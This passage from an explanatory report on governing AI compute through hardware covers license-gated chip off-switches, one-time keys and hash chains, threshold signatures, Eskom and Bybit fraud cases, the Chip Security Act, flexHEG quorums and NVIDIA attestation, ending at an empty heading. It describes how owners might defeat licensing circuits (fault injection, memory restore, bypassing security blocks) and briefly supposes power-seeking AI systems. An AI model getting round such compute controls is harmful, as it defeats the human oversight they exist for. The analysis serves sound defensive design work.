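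Another way to limit hoarding is to put an expiry date on each license. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents after their release, uses signed licenses with both a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip then needs a clock that its owner can't stop or set back, which is hard to provide on a chip that is offline and has no trusted source for the time.

Short licenses limit hoarding and let the controller stop a chip quickly, but they make honest owners more dependent on the controller. If licenses last an hour, a two-hour network failure halts everyone's work. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time to restore communication or deliver licenses by satellite or on a physical storage device. But an owner could then keep computing for days after the controller refused to renew.

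### Getting around the lock

An attacker can also attack the circuits that act on the cryptography's result, without breaking the cryptography itself. Petrie considers an owner who rearranges a computation to use only parts of the chip with no security block. The defence is to check the chip's layout before manufacture and ensure that every path for data or arithmetic passes through several security blocks.

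Other attacks disturb a circuit at the moment it checks a license, or physically alter it so that it always gives permission. Petrie's main defense is to use many blocks, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip's ordinary circuits, some of which would sit right beside the security circuits. The blocks could also check licenses at random moments, so that one disturbance would not affect them all, and could cancel their allowance if they detected interference. The parts of the most advanced chips are too small for most common circuit-editing equipment to alter reliably.

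If the blocks failed independently and an attack worked on each one 99% of the time, the chance that it would work on all 10,000 would be about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But an attacker may be able to try again on the blocks that resisted. Blocks copied from one design would also not be fully independent, because they would share any mistake in it. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different circuits and different cryptography. Each added kind needs testing, since a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner has a valid license.

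Petrie presents the off-switch as a design and doesn't report building one. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built and tested a related device, a gate that sits between a processor and a small AI accelerator and lets through only approved jobs. A separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting its full list of instructions together with a sequence number. Before releasing any part of a job, the gate checks the entire job, checks that the sequence number is higher than the last, and marks the approval as used.

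El-Hadedy tested the gate on real hardware running a language model. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. One pass through the model took 210 jobs, so the gate delayed each pass by about two thousandths of a second. The tests are good evidence that a simple circuit can enforce single-use permission with little delay.

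They do not show that the circuit would withstand attacks by its owner. El-Hadedy designed the gate against faulty or hostile software and left out physical attacks. The gate shares a secret key with the board that approves jobs, and a reset erases both the key and the memory of past jobs. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that untrusted people cannot reset it. That assumption would fail for a licensed AI chip, because its owner controls the power supply. Petrie's blocks also lose their memory at a reset, but they restart with no allowance and a new nonce, so the owner gains nothing by switching them off.

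### When permission runs out

A chip without a valid license doesn't have to stop completely. O'Gara and colleagues describe "throttling", which could switch off one function, such as moving data to memory, or slow the whole chip down. A chip held to 1% of its normal speed might still be able to save its work and respond to a technician, so a late license would do less damage to an honest owner. But 10,000 unlicensed chips running at 1% would still give an attacker the computing power of 100 licensed ones. The slow mode would also leave all the computing circuits running, so the attacker would have to defeat only the speed limiter.

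None of this affects chips that run without a license. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in use will keep working for years, so any such scheme would at first exclude much of the world's computing power. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older hardware.

Firmware updates could bring some existing chips into the scheme sooner, if their owners install them. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the chip's warranty and of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would matter much to someone with smuggled chips.

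## How do schemes with many one-time keys work?

Petrie's licenses depend on digital signatures. The one-time keys scheme, part of the crypto-fed computation proposal, is simpler and needs only a hash function.

Before chip 17 leaves the factory, the controller picks a long random text *s* and a list of random secret numbers, *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ and so on. These numbers are the keys. The controller combines each key with the text and hashes the result:

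*h*ᵢ = H(*s*, *k*ᵢ)

The factory builds *s* and the hashes into the chip and assigns each hash a number of operations. The controller keeps the keys, and the factory never needs to see them. Suppose each hash is worth an hour of full-speed work. To permit an hour, the controller sends one key, say *k*₅, and the chip does the following:

1. It computes H(*s*, *k*₅) and looks for the result in its list.
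2. If it finds a match, it permanently erases that hash.
3. It adds an hour's worth of operations to its allowance.

When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until another key arrives.

An owner who reads the hashes out of the chip still doesn't have the keys, because nobody knows a practical way to recover a key from its hash. The owner could hash random numbers on another computer and look for a match. Suppose each key has 128 random bits and the chip holds 43,800 hashes, enough for hourly keys over five years. A machine that tried a billion billion numbers a second would take about 250 million years, on average, to find one key.

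The text *s* should be different in every chip. If a million chips shared the same text, an attacker could compare each guess with all their hashes at once, and the average wait for a match would fall to about 250 years.

The scheme needs no nonce to prevent reuse, because *k*₅ no longer matches anything once the chip has erased *h*₅. The controller can therefore send keys without first receiving a random number from the chip, so an offline data center would not have to let any data out. Someone who intercepts the keys can use them only in chip 17, as long as no other chip has the same hashes.

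As with offline licensing, this fails if the owner can restore an old copy of the chip's memory, because the owner could then run the chip forever on one key. *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981) describes a similar danger for computer logins, where restoring a crashed system from a backup can make it accept a password that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

Burning a fuse for each used key would make the erasure permanent, but 43,800 keys would require far more fuses than existing chips have available. The chip should burn the fuse, and check that it has burned, before adding the hour. Otherwise an owner could cut off the voltage for burning fuses and keep reusing the key.

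### Replacing the list with one hash

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 43,800 of them need about 1.4 megabytes. Storing one list per chip may be practical, but if each of 1,000 security blocks had its own list, the chip would need 1.4 gigabytes of protected memory.

Lamport faced the same problem with a list of 1,000 passwords and solved it with a *hash chain*. To make four keys, the controller picks one random secret *x* and hashes it four times in a row. It stores only the last result, H(H(H(H(*x*)))), in the chip. The first key it sends is H(H(H(*x*))). The chip hashes this key once, checks that the result matches the stored value, and replaces the stored value with the key. The second key is H(H(*x*)), which the chip checks against the first. The last key is *x*. An owner would have to reverse the hash function to work out the next key from the current one.

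Even with 43,800 keys, the chip stores only 32 bytes. The chain also makes it easy to recover from lost messages. If three keys go missing, the chip can hash the next one four times to get the value it has stored.

In *PayWord and MicroMint*, Rivest and Shamir used hash chains for small online payments. A customer signs the end of a chain once and pays a merchant a cent at a time by revealing one value after another. By their rough estimate, hashing was 100 times faster than checking a signature and 10,000 times faster than making one. A customer can pay five cents at once by skipping ahead five values. Similarly, a controller could grant a day by skipping ahead 24 hourly keys.

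Rivest and Shamir also describe an idea of Micali's that closely resembles a license. A payment company reveals one value from a 31-step chain each day, but only while the customer's account is in good standing. Merchants turn away customers who can't show that day's value.

The drawback of a chain is that each key reveals all the earlier ones, so a thief who steals the key for hour 30,000 can calculate the 29,999 before it. An owner who restores the chip's original value can also use every key released so far. The chip could avoid this by keeping its original value permanently, burning one fuse for each key used, and hashing every new key all the way back to the original value. Even 43,800 hashes would take well under a second.

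The other way to save space is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, which CoIn uses to audit hidden tokens. The chip stores only the root, and each key arrives with the hashes that connect it to the root. With 43,800 keys, each key needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives exact rules for using such proofs in public logs of website certificates. One rule puts a marker in front of the data to show whether it is an entry in the list or a pair of hashes from higher up the tree. Without the markers, an owner might be able to pass off a pair of hashes as a key.

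| Design | Chip stores | Sent with each key | A stolen key unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 43,800 hashes (1.4 megabytes) | Nothing | One hour |
| Chain | One hash (32 bytes) | Nothing | That hour and all unused earlier ones |
| Tree | One hash (32 bytes), plus a record of used keys | Up to 512 bytes | One hour |

The tree's record of used keys can be a counter if the controller always sends keys in order. If the chip accepts them in any order, the record needs one bit per key, or about 5.5 kilobytes in total.

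### What the keys don't control

A signed license can contain any text, such as an expiry date or the name of an approved program, but a one-time key is only a number. It permits an hour of any computation and stays valid until someone uses it. Similarly, Rivest and Shamir's payments don't specify what the customer is buying.

The list also limits how much a chip can ever compute. Once it has used its last key, a chip with 43,800 hourly keys is useless, even if its hardware still works. The proposer acknowledged this limit but thought the scheme's simplicity might make up for it. The controller could send a new list when the old one runs out, but the chip would need a way to check that the list was genuine. Signing the list would allow this, but then anyone who stole the signing key could load a list of their own.

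The greatest danger is theft of the controller's keys. Whoever steals the full list can unlock all the remaining computation for every chip on it, and the controller can't cancel the keys without changing the hashes inside the chips. Theft of a signing key is worse in one respect, because the thief can use it to produce unlimited licenses.

The controller can reduce the risk by keeping later keys offline, which is especially easy with a hash chain. At the start of each month, staff could take the month's last key from a vault and give it to the server that sends out keys. From it, the server could calculate all the earlier keys for that month but none for the next. A thief who broke into the server would get at most a month of computation per chip.

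### Paying with coins

The proposal's coin-fed scheme uses tradable tokens on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A group of chips has its own wallet of tokens. To compute, a chip destroys, or "burns", some of them by sending them to an address from which nobody can spend them. The controller permits more computation by adding tokens to the wallet. Anyone can read the ledger, so a monitor could measure usage without relying on the controller.

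The weak point is proving to the chip that the burn took place. The chip's messages pass through its owner's network, so the owner could block the burn, send back a false confirmation and keep the tokens. The proposer raised this problem but did not solve it. PayWord avoids it because a merchant can check each payment by hashing it, without asking anyone else.

A hash-tree proof could show the chip that a ledger with a particular root contains the burn. But the owner could invent a ledger and give the chip its root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in certificate logs, where a dishonest log operator could show different versions to different people. The chip could accept only roots signed by a trusted party, but that party could then stop the chip by refusing to sign.

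The proposal also describes a way to combine its schemes. The chip burns tokens and sends a hash of the burn request to the controlling device. The device checks the ledger itself and replies with a signed message containing one-time keys. The owner then can't fool the chip with a false confirmation, because the chip needs the keys to run.

### Petrie's lock without cryptography

Hash chains and signatures would both fail if somebody broke the mathematics behind them. As a precaution, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests adding some security blocks that use no cryptography.

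The factory burns 10,000 random bits into each of these blocks and gives the controller a copy. To request permission, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the license must contain the correct bits at those positions. As with one-time keys, each license uses up part of a stock of secrets. Petrie allows for 100 licenses over five years, roughly one a month plus some for restarts. An owner who saved all 100 licenses would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

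A new request would then require 25 unknown bits on average. Petrie calculates that guessing them would take about 2²⁵ tries, or 34 million. If a delay limited the owner to one try a second, the block would resist guessing for about a year.

However, the owner's chance of success has to be averaged over all possible requests, not calculated from the average number of unknown bits, because some requests are much easier to guess than others. A request with 15 unknown bits is about 1,000 times easier to guess than one with 25. At each position, the owner has a 50% chance of knowing the bit and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is 75%. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one guess a second, the owner would succeed after about 20 days on average.

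This assumes the block picks new positions after every wrong answer. If it kept the same positions, the owner could restart the chip until an easy request came up, which would probably be even quicker.

In practice, the owner would probably know less than half the secret, because random requests sometimes repeat positions. 100 licenses would reveal only about 39% of the bits, and guessing correctly would then take about 2.2 years on average. Each correct guess would unlock only one of the chip's many blocks, for one licensing period.

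Requiring more bits per license easily fixes this weakness. With 60 bits per license from a secret of 12,000 bits, the worst case is again about a year. With 100 bits from a secret of 20,000, it is about 99,000 years. But longer licenses don't help if the owner can read the bits directly from the block. A chip that stores only hashes doesn't have this problem.

### Programs that can run only a few times

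One-time keys limit how much a chip computes, whatever program it runs. Cryptographers have also studied programs that can run on any computer, but only a limited number of times. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) introduced programs that work on a single input, reveal nothing but the result and then become useless. A *k-time program* does the same for *k* inputs. *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* (Almashaqbeh, Canetti and colleagues) suggests that a developer could release a trained machine-learning model this way to limit how often people use it.

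Ordinary software can't enforce such a limit because the recipient can reinstall a fresh copy and run it again, as the cryptographer Matthew Green (2022) explains in a blog post also called *One-Time Programs*. This is like restoring a chip's memory to reuse a key. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a small device called a one-time memory, which holds two secret strings, gives the user one of them and erases the other. The program's author encrypts the program so that each bit of input requires a string, with different strings for 0 and 1. Since the user gets only one string for each bit, the program works on only one input.

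As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built these devices. But phones already contain circuits that erase a stored key after too many wrong passcodes, and Green's team worked out how to imitate a one-time memory with several of them. These circuits show that mass-produced hardware can erase secrets permanently, which is encouraging for one-time keys. They are weaker evidence that the erasure would withstand attacks by the hardware's owner, because a phone's owner usually wants it to work. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) notes that hardware devices for one-time programs are hard to build and have had security flaws.

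Almashaqbeh and colleagues propose storing the secrets in proteins instead, because reading a protein sample destroys it and nobody can copy a small amount of protein. But an attacker with better equipment might get several readings from a sample that gives an honest user only one.

Quantum states are also impossible to copy. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) uses them to design programs that allow a set number of queries. For example, a customer could run a powerful AI model without contacting the provider for each query. In another version, the customer can later prove an upper limit on the total amount of computation used, which is close to what a monitor would want from a usage report. These designs are far from ready for data centers, because the customer would need a quantum computer and the security proofs assume an idealised way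 of hiding the program's code.

### Prepaid electricity

Millions of homes already have prepaid electricity meters. The customer buys a code, called a token, and enters it into the meter to add credit. The meter cuts off the supply when the credit runs out. Most of these meters follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS). IEC (2007), an early edition of the international standard, covers systems in which credit travels only one way, from the seller to the meter. As with one-time keys, the meter doesn't have to send anything back.

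According to Industrial News, every token has a unique identifier, which the meter stores so that it can reject the same token later. The seller's system creates tokens on demand, so the meter doesn't hold a list of hashes made in advance. The system makes each token with a secret key for that meter, which it derives from a more general "vending key" under the rules in IEC (2018). It can therefore keep issuing tokens for as long as the meter lasts, but so can anyone who gains control of the system.

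In December 2024, Eskom disclosed that people had used its online vending system to create fraudulent tokens. Daily Maverick's *Eskom to get tough on illegal connections with fines and prosecution for offenders* (2025) reports that employees had colluded to produce them in large numbers. Mawson (2025), in *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach*, notes that Eskom still supplied the electricity when customers entered these tokens. The meters could not distinguish them from tokens that customers had paid for.

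Eskom couldn't estimate its losses from the fraud. TechCentral reports that the company didn't know how many illicit tokens were in circulation or how much electricity each was worth. TechCentral puts the cost of all electricity theft in 2024 at around 23 billion rand, while Daily Maverick gives about 6.4 billion for nearly the same amount of electricity. Neither figure separates the tokens from illegal connections and meter tampering.

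The company responded by restricting physical access to the vending system, improving its monitoring and reviewing irregularities every week. By January 2026, according to The Citizen's *Eskom confirms no new breaches of its online vending system (OVS)*, Eskom said vending fraud had fallen to very low levels. Police were still investigating.

It can be hard to tell where such losses come from. Daily Dispatch's *‘Ghost vendors’ bleeding Eastern Cape municipality dry* (2026) describes a municipality that has lost an estimated 132 million rand since early 2025, supposedly to unauthorised token sellers. A former chair of its public accounts committee called this explanation a decoy, arguing that the system automatically rejects unauthorised sales. But Eskom's experience shows that insiders can get a vending system to issue tokens that nobody paid for.

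South Africa has also had to renew the keys in its meters. Token identifiers come from a limited range, and each meter needs a new key before they run out. Customers can change the key by entering special tokens. By January 2025, Eskom had updated the meters of 5.64 million of its 7.25 million prepaid customers. A controller that had to renew the key lists in AI chips might face similar delays, especially with owners who had found a way to run their chips without keys. Eskom looks for people who bypass their meters by auditing homes with no recorded purchases. A controller could likewise investigate a data center that draws a lot of power but rarely requests keys.

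Stolen permissions would be easier to count with one-time keys than with Eskom's tokens, because the controller creates a fixed number of keys for each chip. If an inspector finds that chip 17 has used 9,000 keys but the controller's records show only 8,000 sent, someone must have leaked the other 1,000. The comparison would not reveal the theft if the person who leaked the keys could also edit the controller's records.

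## Does splitting the signing key among several parties prevent false approvals?

At Eskom, insiders who could use the vending system issued tokens that nobody had paid for. A controller with a single signing key is exposed to the same kind of fraud, and splitting the key is meant to prevent it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, at least three of the five keyholders must approve each license.

### Three ways to split the authority

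The simplest way is to give each keyholder a separate private key. The chip stores all five public keys and accepts a license with valid signatures from three different keyholders. Anyone who sees the license can tell who approved it. The chip has to check more signatures, but one circuit could check them in turn, so Petrie's security blocks would need more time but little more space.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published another way, which splits one private key into shares. If the key is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it, the controller picks a straight line that has height 7 at position 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The keyholders receive its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two keyholders can find the 7. One keyholder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can have any height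 at position 0. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real keys are enormous numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock.

Splitting a key into shares protects it well in storage, but someone has to rejoin the shares to sign a license. At that moment one computer holds the whole key, and whoever controls that computer can copy it and sign later licenses without the keyholders.

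With a *threshold signature*, nobody rejoins the shares. Each keyholder uses a share to calculate one piece of the signature, and the pieces add up to a signature that the chip can check with a single public key. FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in 2024, does this for a type of signature called Schnorr. Someone who held the whole key *k* would pick a secret random number *r* and calculate

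*s* = *r* + *c* × *k*

where *c* comes from hashing the message with some public values. Keyholders can calculate this in parts because it uses only addition and multiplication. On the line above, the key is twice the first share minus the second: 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Suppose *c* is 4 and the first two keyholders pick the random numbers 5 and 6. The first sends 5 + 4 × 20 = 85, and the second sends 6 − 4 × 13 = −46. The total is 39, the same as 11 + 4 × 7, but nobody has calculated the 7.

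FROST takes two rounds of messages. The keyholders first commit to their random numbers, because *c* depends on all of them, and then send their pieces. A keyholder who used the same random numbers for two signatures could give away their share.

Unless the keyholders create the signing key jointly, the whole key exists in one place at some point. RFC 9591 leaves key generation to its users and describes one option in which a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares. A dealer who kept a copy of the key could sign without the keyholders.

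| Method | Chip stores | Where the whole key exists | Does the license show who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Every keyholder's public key | There is no whole key | Yes |
| Shamir's shares | One public key | On the computer that rejoins the shares | No |
| Threshold signature | One public key | Nowhere, if the keyholders created it jointly | No |

The methods also differ when a keyholder has to be replaced. With separate signatures, every chip needs a new public key, which is impossible in Petrie's off-switch because the factory builds the public keys into the wiring. With either kind of share, the keyholders can calculate new shares of the same key for a new group, and the chips need no change. But the old shares still work with one another, so if three of the five former keyholders secretly kept theirs, they could go on signing licenses.

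### Licenses and training runs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early form of the idea, called shareable execution control. Two institutes could give each other some control over the use of their AI systems. The simplest version is a computer that won't run a program until several people have entered their passwords.

Later proposals apply this to the training of large models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes chips that would start a training run only after every required party had signed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this to distributing a veto. Belfield proposes that the states that make advanced chips agree to build in such features, which would also make smuggled chips less useful.

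Approval for a particular training run is harder to enforce than a licence to use a chip for a set period, because the chip must also detect whether its calculations belong to the approved run. A chip that only counts clock cycles can't do this.

Other proposals split the authority to issue ordinary licenses. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum as a defense against key theft. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. This design, called flexHEG, could accept licenses from any one of a set of governments, or require a majority or all of them to sign.

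In 2026 Ansari gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", and noted that no prototype existed. Ansari lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. The delay is probably the smallest problem, since two rounds of messages take little time compared with a months-long training run. Cryptocurrency companies already use split authority to guard billions of dollars, so the cryptography isn't speculative, but nobody has yet built a chip that enforces such approvals on training runs or set up an institution to issue them.

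### How many keyholders should have to agree?

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each key in a given year, and each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time. If all these events are independent, the choice of rule has the following effects:

| Rule | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys in a year | Chance that absences block an approval |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one keyholder | 5% | 5% |
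| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five signatures makes both forged approvals and delays to legitimate work about 40 times less likely than using a single key. Requiring all five makes forgery almost impossible but delays legitimate work almost a quarter of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each key is compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a single event that compromises all five keys, such as an attack on software that every keyholder uses. The chance of defeating the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. For the 5-of-5 rule, it rises from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 100. Adding more keyholders who use the same software would not bring either chance below 1%.

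### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit had kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed.

The thieves succeeded without stealing the signers' keys. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company behind the wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the message the signers signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers' hardware devices kept their keys secret but did not show the message in a form they could easily check. The wallet executed the transaction because it had enough valid signatures.

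A quorum of regulators could make the same mistake if they all relied on one website to show them what they were signing. Petrie's off-switch makes such fraud especially hard to notice, because the regulators would sign random nonces, and a nonce doesn't show which chip it came from. If a single office collected the nonces and passed them to five regulators, an attacker who controlled that office could add nonces from smuggled chips and get five genuine signatures on each.

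Splitting the key helps only if each keyholder has a separate way to find out what the request contains. Keyholders could receive requests directly from the chip owner and decode them on dedicated computers, using software from different suppliers. The signed text should also be something a person can check, such as a chip's identity number and the hours requested.

People could do this for a few large training runs a year, but not for 116,000 license renewals a second. For renewals, the keyholders would have to agree on a policy and let their servers apply it. An attacker would then target the servers or the list of approved chips. If all five servers used the same list, one false entry would be enough to produce a false approval.

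Even careful, independent keyholders can approve a false request if they all rely on the same false information, such as a customer's forged documents.

### A lost key

Later in 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional association for cryptographers, lost the result of its own election. Members had voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the association required all three parts so that two trustees could not collude to read people's votes. One trustee permanently lost their part, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to hold the election again. It said it would move to a 2-of-3 rule.

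This was a key for decryption, but a signing key that needs every share can fail the same way. Unlike the absences in the table, which only delay an approval until the keyholder returns, a lost share under a 5-of-5 rule blocks every later approval. With Petrie's off-switch, no one could replace the public key in the chips' wiring, so every chip that depended on it would stop for good once its last license ran out.

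An attacker might cause such a loss deliberately. *Embedded Off-Switches* considers someone who destroys all the keys for making licenses, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Without backups, the attacker would need to destroy only one key under a 5-of-5 rule, but three under a 3-of-5 rule. But each backup is another copy that someone could steal. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from both theft and loss.

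### Who should control an off-switch?

The case for a remote off-switch starts from the fact that chips are hard to guard in person. Petrie thinks physical control of data centers is the simplest way to govern computing, but companies often place powerful chips where there is little oversight, and chips can be stolen. A switch inside the chip would still work in those cases. Petrie thinks it would be especially valuable if the risks changed quickly, for example if a lab found that a common way of developing AI produced power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons.

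The switch has to work by letting permission expire because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip's owner could block any stop signal. A controller can therefore shut chips down by not renewing their licenses, without sending or signing anything.

That power makes the choice of controller contentious. *Near-Term Enforcement* argues that chip makers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because refusing customers could bring them bad publicity. They could still distribute licenses that a regulator had signed.

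NVIDIA has opposed off-switches altogether. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any off-switch. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, had back doors. NVIDIA denied that they did. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept one authority having so much power over them.

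### The US Chip Security Act

Part of this dispute concerned the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling introduced in May 2025. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill with few changes. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

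The act is about where chips are. The version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June gives the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip.

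The act doesn't require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, writes that the act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring one, so a chip maker could still add one voluntarily. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), the version that a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March didn't require remote shutdown either.

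The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips' locations for US government audits.

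Such tracking could help find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't stop them from computing. It would also do little to reassure a government that objects to American control, because the information would go to Washington and no other state would have a key.

### Would a quorum answer the objections?

Supporters of flexHEG reply that several governments could share control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes giving a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, a veto over changes to the rules that chips enforce. No single state could then use a rule change for its own political purposes. Smaller states could form a bloc that shares one approver's key, and they might split that key further among themselves.

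The number of signatures required determines whom the quorum protects. Suppose five governments share control of licenses. If all five must sign, smugglers will find it very hard to obtain a false license, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, any government with a key can keep its own chips licensed, but a single corrupt or careless government can license anything. A 3-of-5 rule lies between the two, and lets any three governments shut down the other two's chips by refusing to sign.

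*International Security Applications* suggests accepting a license from any one major state, so that disabling someone's chips would require all of them to agree. This would address a government's fear of losing its chips, but it is the 1-of-5 rule in the table above, which is worse at preventing false approvals than a single key.

Voting on rules causes a similar problem. A majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make it share its technology, so major states would probably insist on a veto. If a rule needs three of five votes to pass, a state would have to hold three votes to block it alone. *International Security Applications* gives a formula that works out to two, but the other three votes could still pass the rule. Vetoes would also let the state most willing to take risks prevent stricter rules for everyone.

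A quorum does less to answer NVIDIA's security objection. The chip would still contain circuits that can disable it, and a hacker who found a flaw in them might not need any keys. China would also have to trust that an American company had not secretly given the chip a second public key, because splitting the known key provides no evidence about this. Petrie and colleagues therefore want an open design that every state can examine, and they propose taking sample chips apart to check that they match it.

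### Deadlock

Governments that share an off-switch for chips have to keep agreeing to renew the chips' permission to run. *International Security Applications* describes a basic plan in which each set of rules arrives as a firmware update that expires after perhaps three months. All the approvers must sign the next update before then, or every chip under the scheme locks.

A state that acts as an approver could use the deadline to demand concessions. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. To prevent this, the plan lets a majority of approvers extend the current rules. But if there are only three approvers, any two can still block an extension and make demands of the third.

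Letting a single approver extend the rules would avoid this deadlock but allow a new kind of cheating. For example, all three approvers could sign stricter rules in March, while one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and uses it in its own data centers. Its chips would accept the extension because the signature is valid and they cannot detect that newer rules exist.

The other states would want proof that nobody had signed such an extension. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a signature proves that a state signed something, but proving that it didn't would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it could refuse to sign conflicting updates, but leaves the details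 to future research. The approvers would also need assurance that no copy of the key existed outside the device.

Chips could also report which rules they are running, but a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and then run them in a secret data center.

Deadlock would be easier to bear with a less drastic fallback, in which chips whose rules had expired returned to a permanent set of basic permissions. These might allow any computation on small clusters and the use of AI models that the approvers had already judged safe. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using existing AI systems while governments argued about new ones. But Petrie and colleagues warn that these permissions would be hard to change once the chips were in use. If someone found a way to join many small clusters into a large one, the approvers might have no reliable way to stop it.

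## What does hardware attestation prove about how much a chip has computed?

A controller can't enforce a limit on computation without knowing how much each chip has computed, however it divides its signing key. AI chips already sign statements about themselves, and several metering proposals would build on these.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

NVIDIA's recent data center GPUs have a confidential mode, which lets cloud customers keep their data secret from the company that owns the machines. Before sending anything private, a customer can use attestation to check that a GPU is genuine and is running approved firmware. NVIDIA has published few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the system works from patents, open-source code and experiments on an H100. The process runs roughly as follows:

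1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then mixes its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware to make a second private key, the attestation key. A GPU with different firmware would get a different key.
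3. The verifier picks a nonce and collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the server supplies a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
4. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce and 64 records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
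5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process is identical for single GPUs of Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100.

The GPU's confidential mode works only with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) in the server's main processor (CPU). A TEE is meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Intel and AMD make TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This virtual machine prepares the GPU's work and controls its settings, so an attacker who broke into it could undermine the GPU's protections too.

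A verifier therefore needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Intel runs a service that checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns no attestation. A government that suspects that American chips contain back doors would have to trust two American companies to check them.

### What the signature covers

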